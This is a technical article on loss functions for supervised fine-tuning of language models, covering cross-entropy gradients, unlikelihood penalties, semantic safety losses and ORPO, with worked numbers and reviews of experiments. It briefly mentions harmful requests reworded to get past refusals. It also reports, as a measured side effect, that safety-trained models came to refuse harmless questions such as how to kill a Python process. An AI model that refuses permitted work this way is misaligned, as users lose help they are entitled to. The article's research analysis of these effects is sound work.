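# Auxiliary and modified losses for aligning language models in supervised fine-tuning

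## What supervised fine-tuning optimises and what it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with example responses. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but a plausible continuation of a request often doesn't answer it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct this by collecting thousands of prompts, writing or generating the responses they want, and training the model to reproduce them. SFT is usually the first step in turning a pretrained model into an assistant, and developers also use it later to adapt a finished assistant to a particular field.

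SFT works by reducing a number called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives more probability to the example responses. Some researchers add an auxiliary loss, a second term multiplied by a coefficient (usually written λ) that sets its weight. Others modify cross-entropy itself, for instance by counting some words more heavily than others. Both methods are meant to add information that a set of good examples does not contain, such as which responses are bad and which existing behaviours the model should keep.

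### Cross-entropy and its gradient

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p, with the sum running over the whole vocabulary:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Cross-entropy at that position is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token y:

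L = −log p(y)

Many papers call the same quantity negative log-likelihood. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The loss for a whole response is the sum or the average over its tokens. At every position the model receives the prompt and the demonstrated text so far, never its own earlier output.

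Each training step changes the model's weights so as to lower the loss. The simplest way to follow what happens is through the logit gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(j))

The first term contributes −1 to the derivative with respect to the demonstrated token's logit and 0 for every other token. The derivative of the second term with respect to z(k) is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum, which is p(k). The logit gradient g is therefore p(k) for every token except the demonstrated one, where it is p(y) − 1. This is the model's probabilities minus a "one-hot" target, a list with 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for everything else. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the general rule that, for cross-entropy against any target distribution q, the logit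 gradient is p − q.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The example response contains C, the third token. The target is (0, 0, 1), and the logit gradient is

(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) − (0, 0, 1) = (0.6, 0.3, −0.9)

Training moves against the gradient, so the logit of C goes up and the logits of A and B go down, A's twice as fast as B's. The three gradients sum to zero, as they always should. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard code sometimes breaks this rule. When the demonstrated token's logit is far above the rest, rounding sets its gradient to exactly zero but leaves the others nonzero.

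A token's probability can rise even when its logit falls. Suppose training moved the logits directly, with a step size of 0.1 (in reality it changes the weights, which in turn change the logits). After one step the probabilities are about 0.585, 0.302 and 0.113. B has become slightly more likely, although its logit fell and it was not the demonstrated token, because A's logit fell further and C did not gain all the probability that A lost. B's probability rises again on the second step and falls from the third. The effect is tiny here, but the experiments on real models described below show the same pattern.

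### The implied target

Proposed replacements for cross-entropy are hard to compare as formulas. Some scale the loss at each token, others add a term, and the loss values themselves are no help, since two formulas can have different minimum values. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, get round the problem by running the derivation backwards. Cross-entropy against a target Q has the logit gradient p − Q. For any other loss with logit gradient g, one can therefore compute

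Q = p − g

and read off the next-token distribution towards which the loss pushes the model. This is the implied target. For plain cross-entropy it is the one-hot target again: 0.6 − 0.6, 0.3 − 0.3 and 0.1 + 0.9 give (0, 0, 1).

The table shows the same subtraction for three other losses that Xie and colleagues discuss, using the three-token example. Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with a uniform one, here 70% one-hot and 30% uniform. Probability-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss at each token by the probability the model already gives that token. GEM, which is meant to keep a model's outputs diverse, subtracts a second cross-entropy term measured against a sharpened copy of the model's distribution (here with a sharpening parameter of 0.5).

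| Loss | Logit gradient for A, B, C | Implied target for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.6, 0.3, −0.9 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Label smoothing | 0.5, 0.2, −0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Probability-weighted cross-entropy | 0.06, 0.03, −0.09 | 0.54, 0.27, 0.19 |
| GEM | 0.78, 0.20, −0.98 | −0.18, 0.10, 1.08 |

Label smoothing and probability weighting both soften the supervision, but their targets are very different. Label smoothing still raises the probability of C to 0.8 and divides the remainder evenly between A and B, whatever the model gave them before. Probability weighting raises C only to 0.19 and keeps A twice as likely as B. Xie and colleagues describe most SFT losses by these two choices: how much probability the target puts on the demonstrated token and how it distributes the rest.

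The negative entry for GEM cannot be a probability. It means that GEM pushes A's logit harder than cross-entropy could with any valid target distribution. Xie and colleagues treat it as a signed extension of their framework.

With an auxiliary loss, the gradients of the two terms add and the model's own probabilities cancel, so the implied target is the one-hot target minus λ times the auxiliary loss's logit gradient. Anything the auxiliary loss contributes at the output therefore appears as a departure from the one-hot target (0, 0, 1).

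These targets depend on the model's current probabilities and on the loss's overall scale. Under probability weighting, the target for C would be 0.75 if the model already gave C a probability of 0.5. Doubling cross-entropy changes the implied target to (−0.6, −0.3, 1.9), although the update has the same direction and, in plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate would undo the change. Xie and colleagues divide out the total weight before comparing losses that combine the one-hot target with a second distribution. An implied target describes the push at only one position in one response. The same weights serve every prompt and response, so the push also moves probabilities elsewhere, where much of what goes wrong in SFT happens.

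### No penalty aimed at bad responses

Example responses show a model what to produce. To record what it should avoid, developers use preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Jurafsky and Martin give examples adapted from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. For the prompt "What is malaria?", the chosen response quotes a public health page, while in the rejected one the assistant claims not to know. For a question about garlic and colds, the chosen response is that garlic can help but may make you smell, and the rejected one exaggerates garlic's benefits by calling it a natural antibiotic. A rejected response need not be dangerous, and is often fluent, on topic and somewhat worse than the chosen one.

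SFT on preference pairs uses the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. In a pilot study for *ORPO*, which adds a preference term to cross-entropy, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together during training, and the rejected responses sometimes ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

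Hong and colleagues attribute this to a missing penalty. In the cross-entropy formula, all tokens except the demonstrated one have a coefficient of zero, so, they argue, the loss neither penalises nor rewards them directly. This is true of the formula as written but too strong a claim about the gradient. In the three-token example, the gradient pushes both A and B down, because the probabilities must sum to one. But cross-entropy has no push aimed at the bad token. If A opens a good alternative answer and B opens a harmful one, A gets a downward push of 0.6 and B only 0.3, and B gains probability for the first two steps.

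Another reason for the rise in the pilot is that responses share weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break down the effect of one training step on any other response into three factors. One is the logit gradient just derived. Another accounts for the softmax, where raising one token's probability lowers the others'. The third measures similarity, meaning how much a weight change that helps the training response also changes the logits for the other response. When two responses are similar in this sense, training on one also raises the probability of the other.

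Chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF are similar on most measured properties. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, refusals make up about 72 to 73 per cent of both groups, and the two have nearly identical distributions of semantic similarity. Rejected responses more often have high toxicity scores, but those are outliers. A model that learns to write in the style of an assistant from the chosen responses also learns most of what it needs to write the rejected ones.

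Ren and Sutherland's own experiments qualify the pilot's result. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on the chosen responses for 5,000 prompts. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of the chosen responses and of others the models had not trained on. The probability of the chosen responses kept rising, while that of the rejected responses rose slightly and then fell. Paraphrases of the chosen responses also rose and then fell in probability, but randomly shuffled words, which resemble no natural response, fell from the start. Their explanation is that training on the chosen responses also raises the probability of similar ones, but this effect weakens as the model fits its examples and the logit gradient shrinks. The general downward pressure on all undemonstrated responses then outweighs it.

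The two results are compatible if the OPT-350M run was still in the early phase, although differences between the models could also explain the gap. In either case, the loss had no term that directly made the rejected responses less likely. A designer who relies on cross-entropy alone to do this depends on a side effect that appears late in training and also makes good alternatives less likely.

SFT can still teach caution by example. Jurafsky and Martin cite work by Bianchi and colleagues, who mixed safe answers to harmful questions into a large instruction dataset and found that 500 of them were enough to reduce harmful output substantially. Training on a refusal makes refusing more likely, but it doesn't distinguish replies the model should avoid from those that merely differ from the example.

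### Equal trust in every demonstrated token

Cross-entropy averaged over tokens gives each demonstrated token the same weight in the loss, so a wrong digit in a dose is weighted the same as an unusual adjective. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) points out that some tokens carry more knowledge than others, and separates the tokens of a response into answer, citation and surrounding prose.

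SFT weights every demonstrated token equally in the loss, but it corrects the model most strongly on tokens the model considered improbable. The push on a demonstrated token's logit is 1 minus its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05 and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.9, eighteen times as much. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as both the strength and the weakness of SFT. A token may be improbable because the model lacks knowledge that the example supplies, in which case the developer wants a strong correction. But it may also be improbable because the model had a sound alternative and the example is careless, idiosyncratic or wrong, and at the same probability the push is just as strong.

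Most prompts have many good answers. A proof can take several routes, and a summary can open in many ways. The one-hot target adds the assumption that only one continuation is right, since it gives every alternative token a probability of zero at each position.

How much harm this does depends on the fit between the examples and the model. Xie and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on several open models with the same 23,000 medical reasoning examples. Average accuracy over ten medical tests rose from 22.6 to 47.4 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B but fell from 48.5 to 40.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of LLaMA's gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format, which base models often fail to do. Qwen's loss is harder to explain away, because the model already did fairly well and the researchers describe the examples as high-quality. The result doesn't isolate the cause, but it is what one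 would expect if imitation at full strength overwrote better behaviour the model already had.

### No protection for earlier behaviour

The cross-entropy loss is computed only on the training prompts and their example responses. If a model used to write good code or refuse to help with a burglary, and the new examples involve neither, losing those behaviours does not increase the loss.

In other forms of training developers do pay for such losses explicitly. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model trained only to maximise a reward, on a limited set of preference data, will typically forget most of what it learned in pretraining. The usual remedy has two parts. One is a reference model, a frozen copy of a model, normally taken before the training in question, which serves as a fixed point for measuring how far the trained model has moved. The other is a penalty on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler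 divergence) between the two. For two probability distributions a and b over the same tokens it is

KL(a, b) = Σ a(k) log(a(k) / b(k))

The KL divergence, KL(a ‖ b), is zero when the distributions a and b are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose the reference model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The divergence is 1.03 with the fine-tuned model as a, and 0.79 with the reference model as a. The first order is most sensitive to probability the fine-tuned model adds to tokens the reference model gave little, and the second to probability it removes from tokens the reference model favoured. Papers that report "a KL penalty" do not all use the same order.

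Standard SFT has no term that penalises distance from the base model, and it moves models a long way. *SRFT* (2025), a study of combined supervised and reinforcement training for reasoning, compared models' output distributions before and after training and found that SFT shifted them further from the base model than reinforcement learning did. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the model improved while moving back towards the base model, which suggests that some of SFT's shift was unnecessary.

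In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined how fine-tuning changes a model internally. He fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, one for each of four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The models' internal activations hardly changed, and their cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning stayed at or above 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. He then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into many separate features, which researchers can often label by topic. At a late layer of the model trained on logical inference, the similarity between the features before and after fine-tuning fell to 0.56.

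Many of the disturbed features had nothing to do with the task. At that late layer, five of the twenty features that mathematics training disrupted most concerned computer code, as did four of the ten for logical inference, though neither dataset contains code. These are small samples from a single small model. Chopra did not test whether the models had become worse at programming, so his evidence supports only the narrower point that SFT on one task also disrupts features unrelated to it.

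In safety, the relevant behaviour is mostly refusal. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. These requests are usually reworded to get past refusals. The rate depends on how clever the rewordings are and on who or what judges compliance, so rates from different test sets are not comparable. Cross-entropy on a new task does not measure the attack success rate, which can rise during fine-tuning even when every new example is harmless.

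### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can supply the missing information in five ways. The most direct is to penalise unwanted outputs by marking particular tokens or whole responses as bad and adding a loss term that lowers their probability. In the three-token example, this term would lower the probability of B directly, whatever happens to A.

When the data consist of preference pairs, the loss can compare the chosen and rejected responses. Some methods, such as ORPO, add a preference term to the supervised loss. Others start from a preference loss and add cross-entropy on the chosen response to stop its probability from falling.

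A modified loss can also leave out bad responses and change how strongly the model imitates each demonstrated token. For example, a weight of 0.5 changes the logit gradient at a token from (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) to (0.3, 0.15, −0.45). The gradient at that token keeps its direction but is half as large, so the benefit depends on choosing the right tokens to weaken.

A drift penalty is meant to preserve the model's earlier behaviour. It increases the loss as the model's output probabilities or weights move away from those of an aligned reference model.

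The last place is inside the network, where auxiliary losses act on internal activations. Such a loss may have no gradient with respect to the logits at the position where it applies. The implied target then remains (0, 0, 1), as in plain SFT, and a designer has to look at the activations to see what the added term is doing.

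## Penalising unwanted outputs

Later penalties on unwanted outputs usually start from the one that Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. For a token c that the designer has marked as bad, the unlikelihood term is

L = −log(1 − p(c))

The unlikelihood loss for an unwanted token c is 0 when the model gives c no probability, and it grows as p(c) approaches 1. Welleck and colleagues multiply this loss by a coefficient and add the result to the cross-entropy loss.

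The implied target follows from two slopes. The slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the slope of p(c) with respect to its own logit is p(c)(1 − p(c)). Their product, the logit gradient on the bad token, is simply p(c). For every other token k the logit gradient is −p(c)p(k)/(1 − p(c)). Subtracting these from the model's probabilities gives

Q(c) = 0 and Q(k) = p(k) / (1 − p(c))

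The target is the model's distribution with the penalised token removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. In the three-token example, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, penalising A gives a target of (0, 0.75, 0.25).

The target does not specify what should replace A. B gets three quarters of the probability only because the model already assigned it a higher probability than C, and if B begins another harmful answer, the penalty has made that answer more likely. Adding cross-entropy on C does not fully solve this. With a coefficient of 1, the combined logit gradient is (1.2, −0.15, −1.05), so training raises the logits of both B and C. Welleck and colleagues give the general rule that, at this coefficient, training raises the logit of every other token whenever the bad token has a probability above 0.5.

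If A and B are both marked as bad and each has its own penalty term, the two terms together give a logit gradient of (0.34, −0.15, −0.19), so training raises B's logit. Until p(A) falls below 0.5, A's penalty raises B's logit by more than B's own penalty lowers it. A single term for the whole group, −log(1 − p(A) − p(B)), avoids this problem and has the target (0, 0, 1).

### Repetition and contradiction

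Unlikelihood training began as a way to reduce repetition. Language models of the time tended to repeat the same phrases when they always chose the most probable next word. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and found that 44 per cent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text.

They applied the penalty in two forms. In the token-level form, the model reads human text, and at each position the penalty applies to every word that has already appeared, except the correct next word. In the sequence-level form, the model writes its own continuation of 100 tokens, and the penalty applies to each token in a repeated phrase. The sequence-level form is slower because the model must generate text during training, but it corrects mistakes the model makes in its own writing. Token-level training reduced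 duplicates to 28 per cent, and 1,500 further updates, about half of them sequence-level, reduced them to 6 per cent. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's text to the baseline's in 41 of 50 comparisons.

In a control experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the words in the model's continuations, whether or not those words repeated anything. Duplicates on the validation set fell from 43 to 25 per cent with the random penalty, and to 13 per cent with a penalty on repeated phrases. More than half of the improvement therefore required no information about which words were bad. Making the model less confident in its own output seems to have been enough to prevent much of the repetition.

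Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended unlikelihood training from repetition to contradiction. They took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent, neutral or contradictory, trained a dialogue model on the acceptable replies with cross-entropy, and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictory ones. The model assigned a higher probability to a neutral reply than to a contradictory one in 18 per cent of test cases before this training and 78 per cent afterwards. The perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose from 11.4 to 11.9.

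The probability the model gave a reply depended on the context, not only on the words in the reply. When the speaker disliked running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 227 and "I despise running" one of 9, and the order reversed when the speaker liked running. The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 36 to 64. Some good replies also became less likely. In the sentence-pair test, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6 for replies that agreed with the first sentence but had not followed it in a real conversation. All these figures measure the probability of replies that the researchers supplied, which is easier to change than what a model writes freely.

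### Whether the gradient explodes

Later papers often describe the unlikelihood loss as unstable. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) says that its gradient "explodes" as the bad token's probability approaches 1. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for replacing it.

The loss and its slope with respect to the probability p, 1/(1 − p), both grow without limit as p approaches 1. But training changes p through the logits, and near 1, p hardly responds to its logit. The two effects cancel, so the gradient with respect to the logit has size p, which can never exceed 1. Pei and colleagues derive this result in an appendix. Tuan and Wang single out the term that raises the good token's logit, β · p(bad) · p(good) / (1 − p(bad)), where β is the coefficient. Because the probabilities sum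 to one, p(good) is at most 1 − p(bad), so this term is at most β. Cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the target token's logit is also at most 1 in size. Code that rounds p to exactly 1 will take the log of zero, but a small floor under 1 − p prevents this.

The obvious penalty, reversing cross-entropy to minimise log p(c), is more dangerous. It pushes the bad token down with strength 1 − p(c). The table compares the two penalties at four probabilities.

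| Probability of the bad token | Unlikelihood: loss | Unlikelihood: push | Minimising log p: loss | Minimising log p: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.999 |

Unlikelihood loss pushes an unwanted token's probability down strongly when the model is likely to produce the token, and hardly at all when it is not. Minimising log p, where p is that probability, does the reverse. It barely corrects a confident mistake, but pushes at almost full strength on a token that the model would produce once in a thousand tries. Log p also has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making an already improbable token less probable. These updates can affect all the model's other text, because the same weights produce it.

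### Words that good and bad responses share

The unlikelihood loss can ruin a model's language even when its gradient is bounded, usually because good and bad responses to the same prompt share many words. Tuan and Wang give the example of "I'm doing great today" and "I'm doing great yesterday", where only the last word should be penalised.

At a shared word, with the same text before it, cross-entropy pushes the logit up by 1 − p and unlikelihood pushes it down by βp. The two balance when

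p = 1 / (1 + β)

With a coefficient of 1, training therefore pulls the probability of every shared word towards 0.5, even when the word is obviously correct, so the model becomes just as likely to write something else. With a coefficient of 0.1, the balance point is 0.91, which does much less harm. Tuan and Wang blame strong negative gradients for the broken language that unlikelihood training can cause. The balance point is a simpler explanation, since it would have the same effect at any learning rate.

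They favour a different penalty, ExMATE (exponential maximum average treatment effect), which *CausalDialogue* (2022) introduced to make dialogue models' responses depend more on the preceding turn. ExMATE takes the bad response's average log-probability per token, exponentiates it to get a probability P between 0 and 1, and adds βP to the loss. Where the good and bad responses share a word, the upward push from cross-entropy and the downward push from ExMATE are in the ratio of 1 to βP (for responses of equal length), so the word's probability keeps rising as long as βP is below 1. The penalty also shrinks as the bad response becomes less likely.

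Tuan and Wang compared these losses with DPO, a preference loss that widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses relative to a reference model. They trained Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on the preference pairs in HH-RLHF. DPO produced the widest gap in probability between chosen and rejected responses, but it greatly increased perplexity on the chosen ones. ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and the second-widest gap, though its gap was only slightly wider than those of plain SFT and unlikelihood.

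They then had GPT-4 judge responses from the smaller model. ExMATE won 47 per cent of comparisons with DPO and lost 40. Against SFT followed by DPO, the more usual approach, it won 32 per cent and lost 36. When ExMATE replaced SFT before DPO, the combination won 56 per cent and lost 38. None of the three comparisons included unlikelihood. The results support using ExMATE before DPO more than using it instead of DPO. They are now mostly of historical interest, since Pythia models are small and weak by present standards.

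### Pushing away from the meaning of an unsafe answer

The unlikelihood loss treats every token except the penalised one alike. If tokens A and B are near-synonyms, penalising A moves most of its probability to B, so the model can give the same harmful answer in other words. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses a penalty that accounts for similarity of meaning to try to prevent this.

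Their measure is the earth mover's distance, the lowest total cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between tokens. The cost of a move is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model, so moving probability to a near-synonym costs little. *EMO* (2023) had used this distance to train models towards human text. Lu and colleagues reverse it and maximise the distance between the model's prediction and the next token of an unsafe answer. Because the distance is slow to compute in general, they use a lower bound. Without its constant, the loss at each position is

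L = −‖e(u) − Σ p(k) e(k)‖²

where u is the unsafe token and e(k) is the embedding of token k, scaled to length 1. The loss cannot fall below −4, so it has no runaway like that of log p.

Suppose that token A is unsafe, B's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A's, and C is unrelated to both. Penalising A with unlikelihood raises B's logit three times as much as C's. The semantic loss raises them almost equally, by 0.043 and 0.038. The exact distance would work better still, raising C's logit seven times as much as B's. When the target is a single token, there is only one way to move the probability, so the distance is Σ p(k)(1 − cos(u, k)), which takes no more compute than the bound. The bound is less effective because it also rewards concentrating probability, and B was more likely than C.

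The training data are easy to obtain. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, after which it would answer toxic prompts. They collected 1,000 of these answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. They then trained the base model again, using cross-entropy on 20,000 Alpaca examples and the semantic loss on the unsafe answers. One baseline replaced the semantic loss with a whole-response version of unlikelihood that they derived from ORPO. Another followed Bianchi and colleagues in training on safe answers to the same toxic prompts.

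The table gives the number of harmful responses to 518 toxic prompts from Llama 7B, added up over four test sets.

| Toxic prompts in training | Semantic loss | Whole-response unlikelihood | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 500 | 1 | 13 | 27 |
| 300 | 4 | 12 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 55 | 80 |

The two penalties do equally well with 1,000 examples, but the semantic loss gains an advantage as the data shrink. For Llama 13B, the penalties performed almost the same down to 300 examples, but at 100 the model gave 6 harmful responses with the semantic loss and 74 with the other penalty. A single test set, I-CoNa, accounts for most of the gap in both models.

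The whole-response baseline may also be weaker than ordinary unlikelihood. Its formula uses the probability of the entire response. For 50 tokens at 0.9 each, that probability is about 0.005, which would leave almost no gradient. The baseline did learn, so the code probably averages over tokens, as ORPO does. A token-level penalty would have been a stronger baseline for the semantic loss, because its gradient on the logit of each of those tokens is 0.9.

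The semantic loss did not reduce response quality. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the Llama 7B model trained with it beat an older OpenAI model on 57.4 per cent of general prompts, compared with 56.1 per cent for plain SFT and 54.5 per cent for whole-response unlikelihood. KTO, a preference method that needs only single responses labelled good or bad, scored 35.5 per cent, but it was disadvantaged by having an untuned base model as its reference model.

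Lu and colleagues had also hoped that training without refusals would stop models from refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, but the models refused more of these questions as they became safer. The relationship between safety and refusals was the same for all the methods, including the one that trained on refusals. To correct this, they added 3,335 harmless prompts containing words from the toxic ones, with answers written by another model. This made the models less safe, and when they raised the coefficient to compensate, Llama 7B began to answer in languages other than English. They attribute this to the machine-written data, but the strength of the penalty is at least as likely a cause, since the problem grew with the coefficient and replying in another language also avoids the penalised English words.

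These results come from base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and from plainly worded prompts. The moderation tool that selected the unsafe training answers was also one of the two measures of harm in the tests, so the results may overstate the benefit of methods that learn to avoid what it flags.

### Selecting the tokens to penalise

The semantic loss still penalises every token of an unsafe answer, including harmless ones such as commas. Pei and colleagues try to penalise only the tokens that make an output bad. Their method, negative self-distillation, is for mathematical reasoning. The method is not SFT, because the model trains on its own solutions instead of example responses, but the penalty could be added to a supervised loss.

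For each problem, the model writes a solution and then a short description of a student with a bad habit that would spoil such a solution. A frozen copy of the original model scores every token of the solution twice, once with only the problem in view (p_ref) and once with the description added (p_neg). The weight of the penalty on a token, called the gate, is

G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref)

A token gets a large weight if the careless description makes it much more probable, and a weight of about zero if it is equally likely in careful and careless work, as a comma might be.

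Pei and colleagues also replace −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), which lies between 0.5 and 1. The push on the token becomes G · p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which peaks at one eighth of G when p is two thirds and vanishes as p approaches 1. Their claim about exploding gradients is wrong, but they argue more convincingly that ordinary unlikelihood pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, which in a mathematical solution are mostly punctuation and fixed phrases. The loss also includes a KL penalty towards the original model, with a coefficient of 0.01. Without it, the model drifted away from the original and training collapsed at around step 120.

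They trained Qwen3 models on the problems in the MATH dataset and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks with extended thinking switched off. The figures are average changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative self-distillation | +2.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| OPSD (imitates a copy of the model that has seen the answer) | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
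| Intuitor (rewards the model's own confidence) | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| TTRL (rewards agreement with the model's majority answer) | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

With thinking mode on, the 4B model's gain shrank to 3.0 points, still the largest of the four.

The gains are clear, but their cause is less so. When Pei and colleagues replaced the description of a careless student with a random Wikipedia passage, which describes no reasoning flaw, the results remained competitive. They also found that the gate still gave style tokens, on average, 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as mathematical tokens. This is better than the 5.4 times they measured for OPSD, but far from isolating errors. Part of the benefit may come from making the model less certain of its output in general, as with Welleck and colleagues' random penalties. However, the trained 4B model wrote words that signal a second look, such as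 "Wait", about twice as often as before.

The bounded penalty may work less well for safety training. A model trained to be helpful can give the first words of a harmful answer a probability close to 1. If a token's probability is 0.99, ordinary unlikelihood pushes it down by 0.99, while the bounded version pushes it down by only about 0.01, even with the gate fully open. Pei and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a token with high probability is usually correct.

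## Adding a preference term to the supervised loss

A preference term trains the model to give the chosen response in a preference pair more probability than the rejected one, and this pressure weakens or stops as the gap widens. It uses only the ordering of the two responses because the rejected one may still be good, whereas an unlikelihood penalty treats the marked response as bad.

Single-stage methods add such a term to cross-entropy on the chosen response:

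L = L_SFT(chosen) + λ · L_pref(chosen, rejected)

Adding a preference term to the supervised loss lets the model learn from demonstrations and comparisons in one training run. The usual alternative takes two runs, SFT followed by training with a preference loss such as DPO, which also needs a reference model. Hong and colleagues count four forward passes per preference pair for DPO, because both models process both responses, and two for a method without a reference model.

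### ORPO

The best-known single-stage method is ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which Hong and colleagues designed after their OPT-350M pilot showed rejected responses becoming more probable during SFT. It starts from the same length-averaged likelihood P as ExMATE. For a response y with m tokens,

log P(y) = (1/m) Σ log p(y_t)

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long response does not score worse merely for being long. The odds of a response, and the odds ratio of a pair, are

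odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

OR = odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)

The preference term passes the log of this ratio through the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and the full loss adds it to the supervised term:

L_OR = −log σ(log OR)

L_ORPO = −log P(chosen) + λ · L_OR

Suppose the chosen response has an average token probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.3. Their odds are 0.667 and 0.429, so the odds ratio is 1.56. The preference term is −log(1.56/2.56), or 0.496, and the supervised term is −log 0.4, or 0.916. With a coefficient of 0.1, the preference term adds about 0.05 to the loss, for a total of 0.966.

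The odds are better understood as a score that rises with P than as the literal odds of producing the response, because P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Hong and colleagues describe odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to produce the response than not, which would be true if P were the probability of the whole response. A 200-token response with a P of 0.4 has odds of 0.667, but the model's chance of writing exactly that response is about 1 in 10^80.

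### The two factors of the gradient

The gradient of the preference term is −δ · h, where

δ = 1 / (1 + OR)

h = ∇log P(chosen) / (1 − P(chosen)) − ∇log P(rejected) / (1 − P(rejected))

Hong and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which would train the model towards the rejected response. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct sign.

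The factor δ measures how badly the model ranks the pair. It is near 1 when the rejected response has much higher odds, 0.5 when the odds are equal, and near 0 when the chosen response has much higher odds. The factor h sets the direction, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Its denominators amplify the gradient when P is high, since 1/(1 − P) is 1.1 at a P of 0.1 and 10 at a P of 0.9, although Hong and colleagues write that they do so when P is low. As with unlikelihood, the gradient on the logits still does not explode. If all tokens in a response have the same probability, the total push on their logits is exactly δ.

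In the worked pair, δ is 0.391. The preference term raises the chosen log-likelihood with a strength of 0.652 and lowers the rejected one with a strength of 0.559. Multiplying both by the coefficient of 0.1 and adding cross-entropy, which raises the chosen log-likelihood with a strength of 1, gives 1.065 and 0.056. The first is nineteen times the second, so ORPO with a small coefficient is mostly SFT.

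This imbalance protects the words that good and bad responses share, which unlikelihood training can damage. When the two responses are the same length, a shared word is pushed both up and down, but the upward push is larger, so its probability rises. The protection can fail if the model strongly favours the rejected response. For example, with a P of 0.4 for the chosen response, 0.9 for the rejected one and a coefficient of 0.2, the upward push is 1.31 and the downward push is 1.86. Such pairs are most likely when the model wrote the rejected response and the chosen one comes from elsewhere.

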